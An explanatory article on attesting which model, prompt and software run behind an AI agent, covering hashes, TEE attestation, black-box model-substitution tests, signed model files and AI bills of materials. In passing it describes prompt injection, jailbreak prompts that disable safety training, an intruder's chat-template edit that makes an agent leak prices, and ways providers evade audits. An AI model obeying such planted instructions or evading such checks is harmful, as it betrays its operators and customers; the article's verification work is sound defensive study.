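# Attesting which model and software run behind an AI agent

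## What an agent is made of, and how a computer proves what it runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and ordinary software carries out those decisions by sending messages, calling other services or spending money. Most agents run on servers that outsiders cannot inspect, so a person or program dealing with one usually has to rely on the operator's claim about which model and software it runs. Attestation provides evidence for that claim. The evidence can be as weak as a declaration the operator signs, or as strong as a report the server's processor signs with a key the operator should not be able to access. Engineers developed most of the method for laptops, phones and network routers before applying it to AI.

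Suppose a company's purchasing agent is negotiating with a supplier's agent. Before revealing how much the company wants to buy, and at what price, the purchasing agent asks what the other agent is running. The supplier's agent replies that it runs version 3 of a well-known open model, behind a named safety filter that stops it from passing one customer's figures to another. That reply is a claim about at least six things.

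| Part of the agent | What it is | How the claim can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training, stored as files | The server holds a smaller model, or an altered copy |
| Precision | How many bits store each number | The operator quantized the weights (stored them more coarsely) to save memory, which slightly changes the outputs |
| Serving software | The program that runs text through the weights, with its sampling settings | An update changed the settings |
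| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before every conversation | Someone edited them yesterday |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that builds prompts, keeps memory and runs the loop; in this example it also contains the safety filter | The operator installed the filter and then turned it off |
| Tools | The functions the agent can call | A patched tool does something new under its old name |

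Everything besides the weights counts as the agent's configuration. A supplier has a reason to lie about the first two rows, since a smaller or more coarsely stored model costs less to run. Model substitution means serving a customer a different model from the one named, or an altered version of it. The supplier may also be wrong in good faith, because a reseller it rents from swapped the model, an intruder controls the machine, or an engineer deployed last month's version. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists misconfiguration and deliberate substitution under one heading among the threats to agencies that score grant applications with AI. That grouping seems right for the purchasing agent too, which ends up with the wrong model either way.

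### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and for the functions in general use, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. SHA-224, for example, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string that begins 730e109b. Adding a full stop after "dog" changes 111 of the hash's 224 bits, and the string then begins 619cba8e. Altering one weight in a hundred-gigabyte file changes the hash just as thoroughly, so anyone who knows the hash of the published weights can check a copy by hashing it and comparing a few dozen characters.

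Hashes have two limits. Comparing them shows whether two files are identical but not how similar they are, so a slightly quantized copy of the right model fails to match, just as an unrelated model would. A matching hash also doesn't prove that a server is running that file. The supplier's agent could copy the correct hash from the model developer's website and send it while running something else.

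A digital signature ties a text to whoever holds a certain key. The signer has a private key, kept secret, and a public key that anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key is the pair (3233, 17) and the private key is 413. To sign a document whose hash is 2790, the signer raises 2790 to the power 413, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, 65. That is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 65 to the power 17 and dividing by 3233, which leaves 2790 again. If someone changes the document, its hash changes and 65 no longer fits. (With numbers this small an attacker could work out the private key in moments, because 3233 is just 61 × 53. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits.)

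The check shows that the holder of the key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, notes that the software under suspicion fills in every field of the signed log of an agent's actions, so after a silent model swap the log can be well-formed and still wrong. Identity credentials have the same weakness. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can hold valid credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that someone has tampered with.

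So the worth of a signed claim depends on who signs it. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a standard field in which an agent's login token would name its model and version. It is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. If the agent platform itself signs the field, the draft forbids receiving services from treating it as independently verified. The claim is stronger if a separate party signs it, or if evidence about the running software comes from the hardware.

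### A processor that reports on its software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. Phones use TEEs to check fingerprints and guard keys; *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives Apple's Secure Enclave as an example. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes a server version in which the program works on decrypted data inside the isolated area. The processor encrypts the results before they go back to main memory, so someone who reads that memory from outside sees only ciphertext.

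Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. A model server needs an operating system, drivers and other software, so a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual machine protected as a TEE, suits it better. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both support this, and Nvidia has offered a matching mode in its data-centre GPUs since 2022. This protection shuts out the cloud company that owns the hardware but not anything inside the virtual machine, so it is important to know what is in there.

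That knowledge comes from measurements, which are hashes of code or data recorded by the hardware or by software that something else has already measured. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), the IETF's reference document on the subject, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a device starting up. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader and then starts it, and the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel. The kernel could then hash an application. The bootloader has to record the kernel's hash before starting it, because a corrupted kernel could report a false hash for itself.

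The record itself usually sits in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. Each new component changes the register $R$ by the rule

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings. The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. On many computers a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), holds such registers. A TPM does not go looking for things to measure, though; other software has to feed it. The same goes for model weights, which typically arrive after start-up and enter the record only if software that is itself in the record hashes them.

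An attestation report contains these measurements and is signed with a key that only genuine hardware should hold. That key and the component that guards it, usually made by the chip maker, are the root of trust, and every later check depends on them. An attacker who extracts the key can sign a report about software that never ran.

### One attestation in order

Remote attestation is the procedure by which a distant party obtains and checks such a report. In the IETF's terms the supplier's server is the attester. The verifier checks the report, and the relying party (here the purchasing agent) acts on the outcome. Two more parties work in the background: the endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the measurement that the verifier should expect. One company can play several of these roles. In the simplest case the purchasing agent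 does its own verifying, and the exchange goes like this:

1. The purchasing agent picks a fresh random value, a nonce, and sends it to the supplier's server.
2. The server passes the nonce to its processor, which puts it into a report next to the measurements and signs the whole.
3. The purchasing agent checks the signature against the chip's public key. To know that this key belongs to a real chip, it follows a chain of certificates, each one a signed statement vouching for the next key, up to a root key of the chip maker that it stored beforehand. It also checks that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way.
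4. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference value. The policy may demand an exact match or accept any of several approved versions.
5. It decides. A match might release the order volumes. Without one, the agent might ask only for public list prices, or break off.

The nonce stops the supplier from replaying a report that it saved before changing the software. However, it shows only that the processor signed the report after the purchasing agent requested it. The measurements in the report may date from a start-up weeks earlier, and the server's state can change right after signing. The IETF document also allows timestamps, but many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own.

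Step 4 requires a reference value, and finding a trustworthy source for it is the harder problem. If the supplier provides the value, a match shows only that the server runs whatever the supplier hashed. The purchasing agent needs a source it trusts to connect the value with a model and a filter that it has some reason to trust. An attacker who can alter the stored reference values can pass the check without breaking any hardware.

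A relying party that does all this alone must keep up with several chip makers' certificates and with lists of current software, so it may prefer to leave the work to a specialist. The IETF architecture describes two ways to do this. In the background-check model, the supplier's server gives its report to the purchasing agent, which forwards it unread to a verifier, much as an employer contacts a university about an applicant's degree. In the passport model, the server sends the report straight to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any number of customers. Each customer needs only the verifier's key and never has to parse a hardware report, but must decide how old a result it will accept. A background check can be fresh for every deal, but the customer then depends on the verifier each time. It also gives the customer the full report, and an attacker could use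 a report that reveals outdated firmware to find weaknesses.

Sokolov ran a small version of the exchange on one workstation, using a program that imitates a TPM. One register held a stand-in for the model's hash, and the signed report covered that register, the nonce and a hash of the outcome in the agent's action log. The check passed when nothing had been altered. When Sokolov changed the model's entry, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference. The check also failed when he paired an old report with a new nonce, or a forged outcome with a genuine report. This is evidence that the logic is sound but little more, because the test used no real chip and the "model" was a label, not a hashed file of weights.

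### Four different questions

People use "verified" for at least four things, and a method that settles one of them may be silent on the rest.

A signed list of hashes can show which files the developer published. A model card, the document in which developers describe a model's training and intended use, cannot. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model matches the description. Even a complete and accurate list of files does not show what any particular server is running.

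Remote attestation can show what a server loaded, but only for the components it measures. Proposals for agents differ a lot in what they cover. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a simulated system for agents that work across organisations, compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs, but leaves out the program binary, the container image (the software package it runs in) and the host machine. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) defines report fields for the hash of the weights, the software list and the services an agent may call, and leaves prompts and tools as possible later additions. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), covers the most of the three, including the GPU, the agent's code, its models and add-on weights, and the user's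 inputs.

Many agents contain no model and send each request to another company's model over the internet. When that model's weights are proprietary, Messous and colleagues suggest identifying it by a name that the verifier can match against an endorsement from the provider. The purchasing agent is then relying on someone's word again, though the provider's word may be more trustworthy than the supplier's.

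A server can load the approved model and still get a given answer from elsewhere. McGuinness explicitly allows for this. The model field describes how the agent is set up, and it remains true even if individual operations go to fallback or auxiliary models. Tying one answer to one software state takes a further step, such as putting a hash of the answer into the signed report. Sokolov's test did that for its logged outcome, and Omega does it for the input and the result. Even then, an outsider may not be able to check the answer by rerunning the computation, because models usually pick their words partly at random.

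None of the checks above shows how the agent will behave. Remote attestation, in Bicakci's words, "does not certify that the model made a good decision". Otsuka and colleagues stress that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. A prompt injection (text planted in an incoming document that the model treats as an instruction) can also turn an agent against its owner without changing any measured file. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) aims to address behaviour more directly with AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. Unlike a hash of the weights, this attestation covers the agent's conduct, but only for actions it has already taken.

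## Testing from outside: resold model access that served other models

If a supplier offers no attestation report, a customer can still compare its answers with the output of the model the supplier named. This test needs no help from the operator, and a customer might want it because some resold model access has served a different model from the one named.

OpenAI, Google and other developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send prompts and receive answers. They don't sell in every country, and some of their models are expensive, so resellers also sell access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "shadow APIs" for resellers that offer proprietary models on their own credentials, help customers get around regional limits and do not disclose where the requests go.

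To find shadow APIs, the team took 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences and identified 92 projects that called a language model's API. Of these, 21 sent requests to at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the addresses of those APIs, collected new addresses from the code it found, and repeated the search until no more appeared. This produced 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, so a fair amount of published research relies on anonymous resellers' claims about which model answered.

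Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three of the more popular services, which they label A, E and H. They tried eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service), and sent the same prompts to the developers' official APIs. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 40 points lower through service A than through Google.

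Low scores show that something differs but don't identify the model, so the team used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends carefully chosen questions and finds the closest match among answers from known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one sold. Three more matched the right model, but at over 1.25 times the distance measured for the official API. GPT-4o-mini from service H looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Service A charged OpenAI's price for GPT-5, but its model looked like GLM-4-9B, another small open model.

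### Why a fingerprint is not proof

Zhang and colleagues write that such a match "supports but does not prove" which model is running. The method is probabilistic, and nobody outside the services knew which models they ran. To estimate the error rate, the team set up six endpoints, three honest and three that secretly swapped the model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3% of trials and missed 5% of the swaps. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false match on average, so chance is unlikely to explain eleven.

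The individual matches are less certain than the total. LLMmap matched GPT-5 from services A and E to GLM-4-9B, yet the AIME scores from those services were only 2 to 8 points below the official ones. The similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.33% of those problems when the team ran it separately, so a nine-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have scored so close to GPT-5. The services may have sent different prompts to different models, or they may have served a capable model missing from LLMmap's collection, in which case the tool would still have reported the nearest entry. Four of the eleven mismatches were to a larger or newer model from the same developer (GPT-5-mini from service H was matched to GPT-5), which cost-cutting doesn't obviously explain.

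Gemini-2.5-flash, by contrast, had the correct fingerprint at all three services, but its MedQA score had fallen by about 47 points. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the change in configuration. Endpoints that charged more relative to the official rate did not lose measurably less accuracy, so customers could not rely on price either.

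A passed test also soon goes out of date, since a reseller can switch models the next day. The team recommends mixing test questions into normal use daily or every few thousand requests. Some resellers have put "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but customers who rely on these are again trusting the operator's word.

### Names, writing styles and exam scores

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this on four open models and their quantized versions, 500 times each. The answers named the model family and the developer at most. The models answered questions about size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. An operator can also dictate the reply. When the team added the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" to three other models, those models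 mostly gave the false name.

Another approach is to train a classifier, a second model that learns to recognise each model's style from thousands of samples. In earlier work, classifiers told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of one series with around 80%. Cai and colleagues tried to separate full-precision models from their 8-bit copies by training classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7% for every model and type of classifier, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

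Exam scores are little better at detecting quantized copies. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. A dishonest provider can also recognise the questions from a public exam and send only those to the genuine model.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave up looking for a recognisable style and compared whole distributions of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one source. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), here in its squared form:

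$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the trusted copy $P$ to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the service $Q$, and $k$ scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). The formula adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

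For example, with a yes-or-no question, $k$ can be 1 if two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" 70% of the time and the served model 50% of the time. Two answers agree with probability 0.58 if both come from the trusted copy, 0.50 if both come from the served model, and 0.50 if one comes from each. The squared discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

Real samples never cancel exactly, so the auditor needs to know how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce. One way is to pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recompute the discrepancy, repeating this hundreds of times. If the original discrepancy is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, the auditor rejects the claim that the two models are the same. When the models are in fact the same, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that claim.

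With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. (Power is the probability of detecting a real difference.) Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. They accepted both full and 16-bit precision as legitimate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models. Its Llama-3 8B answers differed from those produced by Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do. But they were also less varied than the reference model's, which could be due to a sampling setting rather than different weights.

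Asking the same question ten times is conspicuous, and a provider that notices can send the repeated prompts to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore send each prompt only once and take the prompts from real user conversations. The auditor's own copy of the model does the repeated work:

1. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the service, once each, and has the local copy answer each of them 100 times.
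2. The local copy scores every answer. At each token it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. A predictable answer scores low.
3. For prompt $i$, the auditor works out where the service's score $s_i$ falls among the $m$ local scores $s_{ij}$:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j: s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\cdot\#\{j: s_{ij}=s_i\}\Big)$$

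where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

4. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 values of $r_i$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test (Cramér–von Mises) measures the squared departure from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods by averaging each test's power over every share of substituted traffic, from none to all. For a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, their test scored 0.392 and the MMD test 0.214. For the 8-bit copy, both scored below 0.05, no better than the false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues had reported good power against 8-bit models, but Cai and colleagues also found very little when they used the MMD test on smaller models. A customer should probably assume that these tests will miss 8-bit copies. Going by the exam scores, substituting an 8-bit copy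 usually also does the least damage.

### What mixing does to the signal

A provider can replace the model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from full-precision Llama models of 70 billion parameters with answers from 8-bit copies of the same models. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the MMD test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest one.

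The formula explains why. The squared discrepancy is also the squared distance between two averages. Each answer corresponds to a vector of features, and $\mu_P$ is the average vector for the promised model $P$. Suppose a share $e$ of the answers comes from a substitute $R$. The mixed service $M$ then has the average $\mu_M=(1-e)\mu_P+e\mu_R$, so

$$\mu_M-\mu_P=e\,(\mu_R-\mu_P)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MMD}^2(P,M)=e^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R).$$

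With $e=0.2$, 4% of the signal is left. In the yes-or-no example, the mixed service answers "yes" 66% of the time instead of 70%, and the squared discrepancy drops from 0.08 to 0.0032.

The rank-based test has the same problem. If a fifth of the answers come from another model, the values of $r_i$ depart from an even spread by a fifth as much as they would under full substitution, and the test squares that departure too. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the squared departure, so this case needs 25 times as many. Roughly the same factor applies to the MMD test. Raising the price of an audit from one dollar to 25 seems affordable, but a sample that large will also pick up small differences unrelated to substitution.

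### How honest providers fail

Two servers running the same weights can give different answers because their software or processors may round numbers or group requests differently. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling, so that the model always chose its most likely next token, and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The outputs never matched exactly.

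Log probabilities allow a finer test. Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token, and an auditor with a copy of the model can compare these values with its own. Cai and colleagues regard this as the strongest software test, because even quantization shifts the values. But the values also shifted when they changed the version of the serving software or the type of GPU, so an auditor has to allow some tolerance, and a provider could choose a substitute model whose values fall within it. Providers can also withhold log probabilities. As of March 2025, four of the eleven providers surveyed, including Anthropic, returned none. After also timing a model server inside a TEE, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test reliably catches a determined provider.

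Formatting can cause a false accusation too. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged it every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the team restored the space, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials. The rank-based test had flagged it in 19% of trials before the fix.

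Added system prompts are a more common cause. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the prompt lengths reported by 75 endpoints on the reselling platform OpenRouter with the lengths expected from the models' official templates. The lengths did not match on 44% of the endpoints, and in some cases the provider had evidently inserted text. The study then ran five small models with unchanged weights and three system prompts: a single blank space, "You are a helpful assistant.", and a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. The MMD test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test did so in 8. With only the blank space added, three of the five models failed the MMD test.

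Whether these alarms count as errors depends on what the customer wants to know. Wang and colleagues are concerned only with the weights, so they treat every such alarm as false. Zhu and colleagues want to catch hidden system prompts, and their test reliably detected prompts written to disable a model's safety training. Those prompts would also matter to the purchasing agent from the earlier example, but the alarm doesn't distinguish between a jailbreak prompt, a polite greeting and a swapped model.

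### Testing which tool a model picks

AgentProv, the test that Wang and colleagues built, does not compare text, partly because of the sensitivity to system prompts. Agents also often return no text to compare, because many serving systems pass on only the structured tool call when a model uses a tool. Developers now train tool use into the weights, so each model tends to choose certain tools when several would work.

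The test measures those habits. One probe asks the model to schedule a team meeting for Thursday at 2pm and offers it four calendar tools with identical descriptions (*create_event*, *schedule_meeting*, *add_event* and *book_calendar_event*). The auditor sends each of 20 such probes 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools every time, and records how often the model picks each tool. The test statistic is the squared distance between these frequencies and those of a trusted reference. This is again an MMD, with a similarity of 1 for the same choice on the same probe and 0 otherwise. Shuffling answers between the two endpoints shows how large a distance chance would produce. The whole audit takes 1,000 queries and costs well under a dollar.

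In tests on 36 open models, AgentProv distinguished all 630 possible pairs and never judged a model to be different from itself. The MMD and rank-based tests also separated every pair, so AgentProv's advantage is fewer false positives. On the 15 cases with added system prompts, AgentProv made one error (7%), compared with error rates of 67% for the MMD test and 53% for the rank-based test. Of nine live OpenRouter endpoints that sell open models, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank-based test two and the MMD test one. Nobody knows which models those nine were running, but five showed signs of an inserted prompt, which is consistent with the text-based tests reacting to prompts.

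The rank-based test needs a local copy of the model to score answers, which in practice limits it to open-weight models. AgentProv can use the developer's official API as its reference, so a customer can check a reseller of closed models. Wang and colleagues ran this check on nine OpenAI models sold through OpenRouter, and all nine passed. A customer can't check the developer's own service this way, because there is nothing independent to compare it with.

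AgentProv has not solved the problem of mixing. In its experiments, one endpoint served GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in varying proportions, and the measured discrepancies closely followed the $e^2$ rule. The middle column below shows the measured values at 0% and 100%, with the values between them calculated from the rule.

| Share of answers from the substitute | Discrepancy by the $e^2$ rule (× 10⁻⁵) | Discrepancy measured (× 10⁻⁵) | AgentProv's verdict |
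|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 | 6.7 | Different model |
| 80% | 4.6 | 4.5 | Different model |
| 70% | 3.7 | 3.6 | Different model |
| 60% | 2.9 | 2.9 | Different model |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.5 | Same model |
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.2 | Same model |
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | Same model |

The 0.75 at the bottom is sampling noise. At 1,000 queries, the provider that swapped half its traffic would have passed the test. Wang and colleagues rightly argue that having to serve the genuine model so often limits what a cheat can gain, but swapping half the traffic still saves a good deal of money.

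Quantization also remains hard to detect. AgentProv accepted both 8-bit models in the experiment and one of the two 4-bit models as genuine. It did better against imitation. A small Qwen model trained to copy a larger one's choices on 48 probes passed on those probes but failed on 12 new ones, so an auditor who keeps some probes secret has an advantage. A provider that recognised the probes and knew the genuine model's usual choice on each could still replay those choices.

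All these tests compare distributions of answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts the MMD and rank-based tests with checks that need the provider's cooperation, in which both sides use the same random seed. The distribution tests also assume that the auditor can send chosen prompts directly to the model. The purchasing agent can't, because it reaches the supplier's model only through a scaffold with its own instructions and tools, and a thousand requests about calendars would look strange in a price negotiation. Wang and colleagues tested a similar case by putting a typical agent framework's instructions in front of six models whose weights had not changed. AgentProv reported a different model for two of them, and the MMD test did so for four.

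## Signed model files and AI bills of materials

A purchasing agent that cannot probe the supplier's model can ask for documents instead. The supplier might send a manifest, a signed list of the files that make up a model, or an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured inventory of an AI system's models, datasets, software and their origins. Both are declarations, and people sometimes expect them to prove more than they can. When Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, it said users could now verify that an application uses exactly the model its developers made, but the signing procedure supports only part of that claim.

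### Signing a folder of files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that the library writes. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on open-source software security.

A model is rarely a single file. The weights may fill dozens of large files, and next to them sit a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), some settings and often a chat template, which arranges the system prompt and the conversation into the text that the model reads. One OMS signature covers the whole folder:

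1. The signing program hashes every file.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a small separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.

To check a copy, the customer's program first verifies the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the files it has, builds a second manifest and compares the two manifests. It should load the model only if they match.

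The signature ties the manifest to a key, but the customer still has to find out whose key it is. A company can use a certificate in which an authority confirms who owns the key. By default, the library uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service that doesn't require publishers to protect a long-lived key. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft and receives a certificate for that account. Sigstore also records the signing in a transparency log, a public record where new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed unnoticed.

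The customer has to tell the program which account to expect, and should get the account's name from somewhere other than the folder the program is checking. Otherwise an attacker could sign an altered model under his own account and supply the matching name. An attacker who takes over the publisher's real account can sign as the publisher. The log makes such a signature visible, but the publisher has to watch for signatures it didn't make.

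### One altered chat template

Suppose a model consists of three files. An intruder leaves the weights alone and adds a line to the chat template, so that every system prompt now ends with an instruction to reveal other customers' prices on request. The hashes below are invented and cut to eight characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the file on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4be19c07 | 4be19c07 |
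| Tokenizer | d2a86f31 | d2a86f31 |
| Chat template | 70c5e8ab | 1f93b2d4 |

The signature check passes because the intruder hasn't touched the manifest. The comparison then fails on the third row, and the program stops with an error. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the error message has included details of the cause since version 1.1.0.

If the intruder put the new hash into the manifest, the signature would no longer match. He could sign the new manifest with his own key, but that fails as long as the customer requires the signer to be the publisher.

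Some of the library's options could let the change through. The library's manual, Sigstore's *model_signing*, shows how a publisher can exclude files from the hashing, using a README file as the example. The verifier can automatically skip the same files, which would be a serious gap if they included the chat template. A customer can also choose to ignore files that are on disk but not in the manifest. An intruder could then add a second template file, which some loading software might use instead of the original.

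The tool itself has also had a bug, which version 1.0.1 fixed. When verification failed, the command-line program still reported success and returned the exit code for success. An automated system that checked only that code would have loaded the altered model.

### The check in NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But an NVIDIA security document describes complete coverage as an eventual goal, so it is safer for a customer to check each model's page for the "Signed" badge.

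NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how a customer running Llama 3.1 70B in a NIM container (NVIDIA's packaged model server) can verify the model's signature. The customer looks up which variant of the model the container uses and the matching catalogue version. They then download the model files, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the verification program on them.

The model, signature and certificate all come from NVIDIA's own service, so someone who took control of it could replace all three together. A careful customer would compare the certificate with a copy saved earlier.

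Meta trained Llama 3.1, but NVIDIA signed the files. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published them, but doesn't show whether they match Meta's release. They may well differ, since the version in NVIDIA's example is labelled "bf16-tool-calling-fix". Google's claim was about the model's developers, but here the customer learns only about the distributor.

The documented steps also have the customer download and verify one copy of the model, while the container runs another that it fetched itself. The container compares its files with a list of unsigned checksums, which may be good enough on a machine that the customer controls. Even there, the customer relies on the container to load the files it checked.

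Other publishers have adopted the format more tentatively. OpenSSF reports that it has integrated OMS into NGC and Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. IBM signs its open Granite models through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes.

### What an AI bill of materials lists

Software companies have for years used bills of materials, which are inventories of the components in their products. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company can search these inventories to see which of its products contain that library. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was already arguing in 2023 that the inventories should cover AI models and their data.

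Two formats are in wide use. SPDX 3 has fields for name, version, supplier and hash, and its AI profile adds fields for model type, training, hyperparameters, performance metrics, limitations, safety risk, energy use and degree of autonomy. CycloneDX labels a component as a "machine-learning-model" and attaches a model card. The card has sections for technical parameters (such as the task, architecture and datasets), performance results, and considerations (such as intended uses and ethical risks).

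Most of these fields describe how a model was made or what it is good for, which helps a company decide whether to adopt it. Only the few fields that identify an exact file or version, especially the hashes, are useful for checking what a server runs.

Governments have tried to settle which entries an inventory should contain at least. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Eleven months later the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of 50 minimum elements in seven groups:

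| Group | Examples of its elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Author of the inventory, the author's signature, date |
| The whole system | Components, data flow, intended application |
| Models | Producer, version, hash of the model file, training methods |
| Datasets | Origin, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security | Filters and other controls, certifications |
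| Performance | Security benchmarks, uptime |

The list is voluntary. Anyone who compiles an inventory without access to the model file should enter the hash as unknown. This will usually be necessary for an agent that sends its requests to another company's proprietary model.

Two months later, CISA and 17 partner agencies updated the baseline for all kinds of software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which adds a hash for each component and a signature by the author, but nothing specific to AI. According to the document, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation.

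### An inventory for the supplier's agent

The supplier in the earlier example claims to run version 3 of an open model behind a safety filter. Its inventory could look like this:

| Part of the agent | What the supplier could enter | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Name, version, producer and hash | The server may load another file |
| Precision | A note among the model's properties | Some serving software can quantize the weights while loading them, from unchanged files |
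| System prompt | A hash of the prompt, as a file or a custom property | A hash doesn't reveal what the prompt tells the model to do |
| Scaffold | The program, its libraries and the safety filter, with versions and hashes | The filter may be installed but turned off |
| Tools | Local tools as software, remote ones as external services | The operator of a remote tool can change it under the same name |

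The formats cover the weights and the scaffold fairly well, since a scaffold is ordinary software, but they cover the system prompt worst. None of the 50 G7 elements mentions it, and CISA lets an inventory omit files that aren't code, although the inventory may include configuration files that matter for security. A supplier could therefore satisfy both lists without disclosing that a system prompt exists.

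The supplier can still add the prompt as a custom property. *Minimum Elements* proposes a program that scores inventories. For an earlier list from Germany's cybersecurity agency, it similarly allows custom CycloneDX properties for some details of how a model was made. But a purchasing agent can compare such entries automatically only if both companies use the same property name and hash the prompt the same way.

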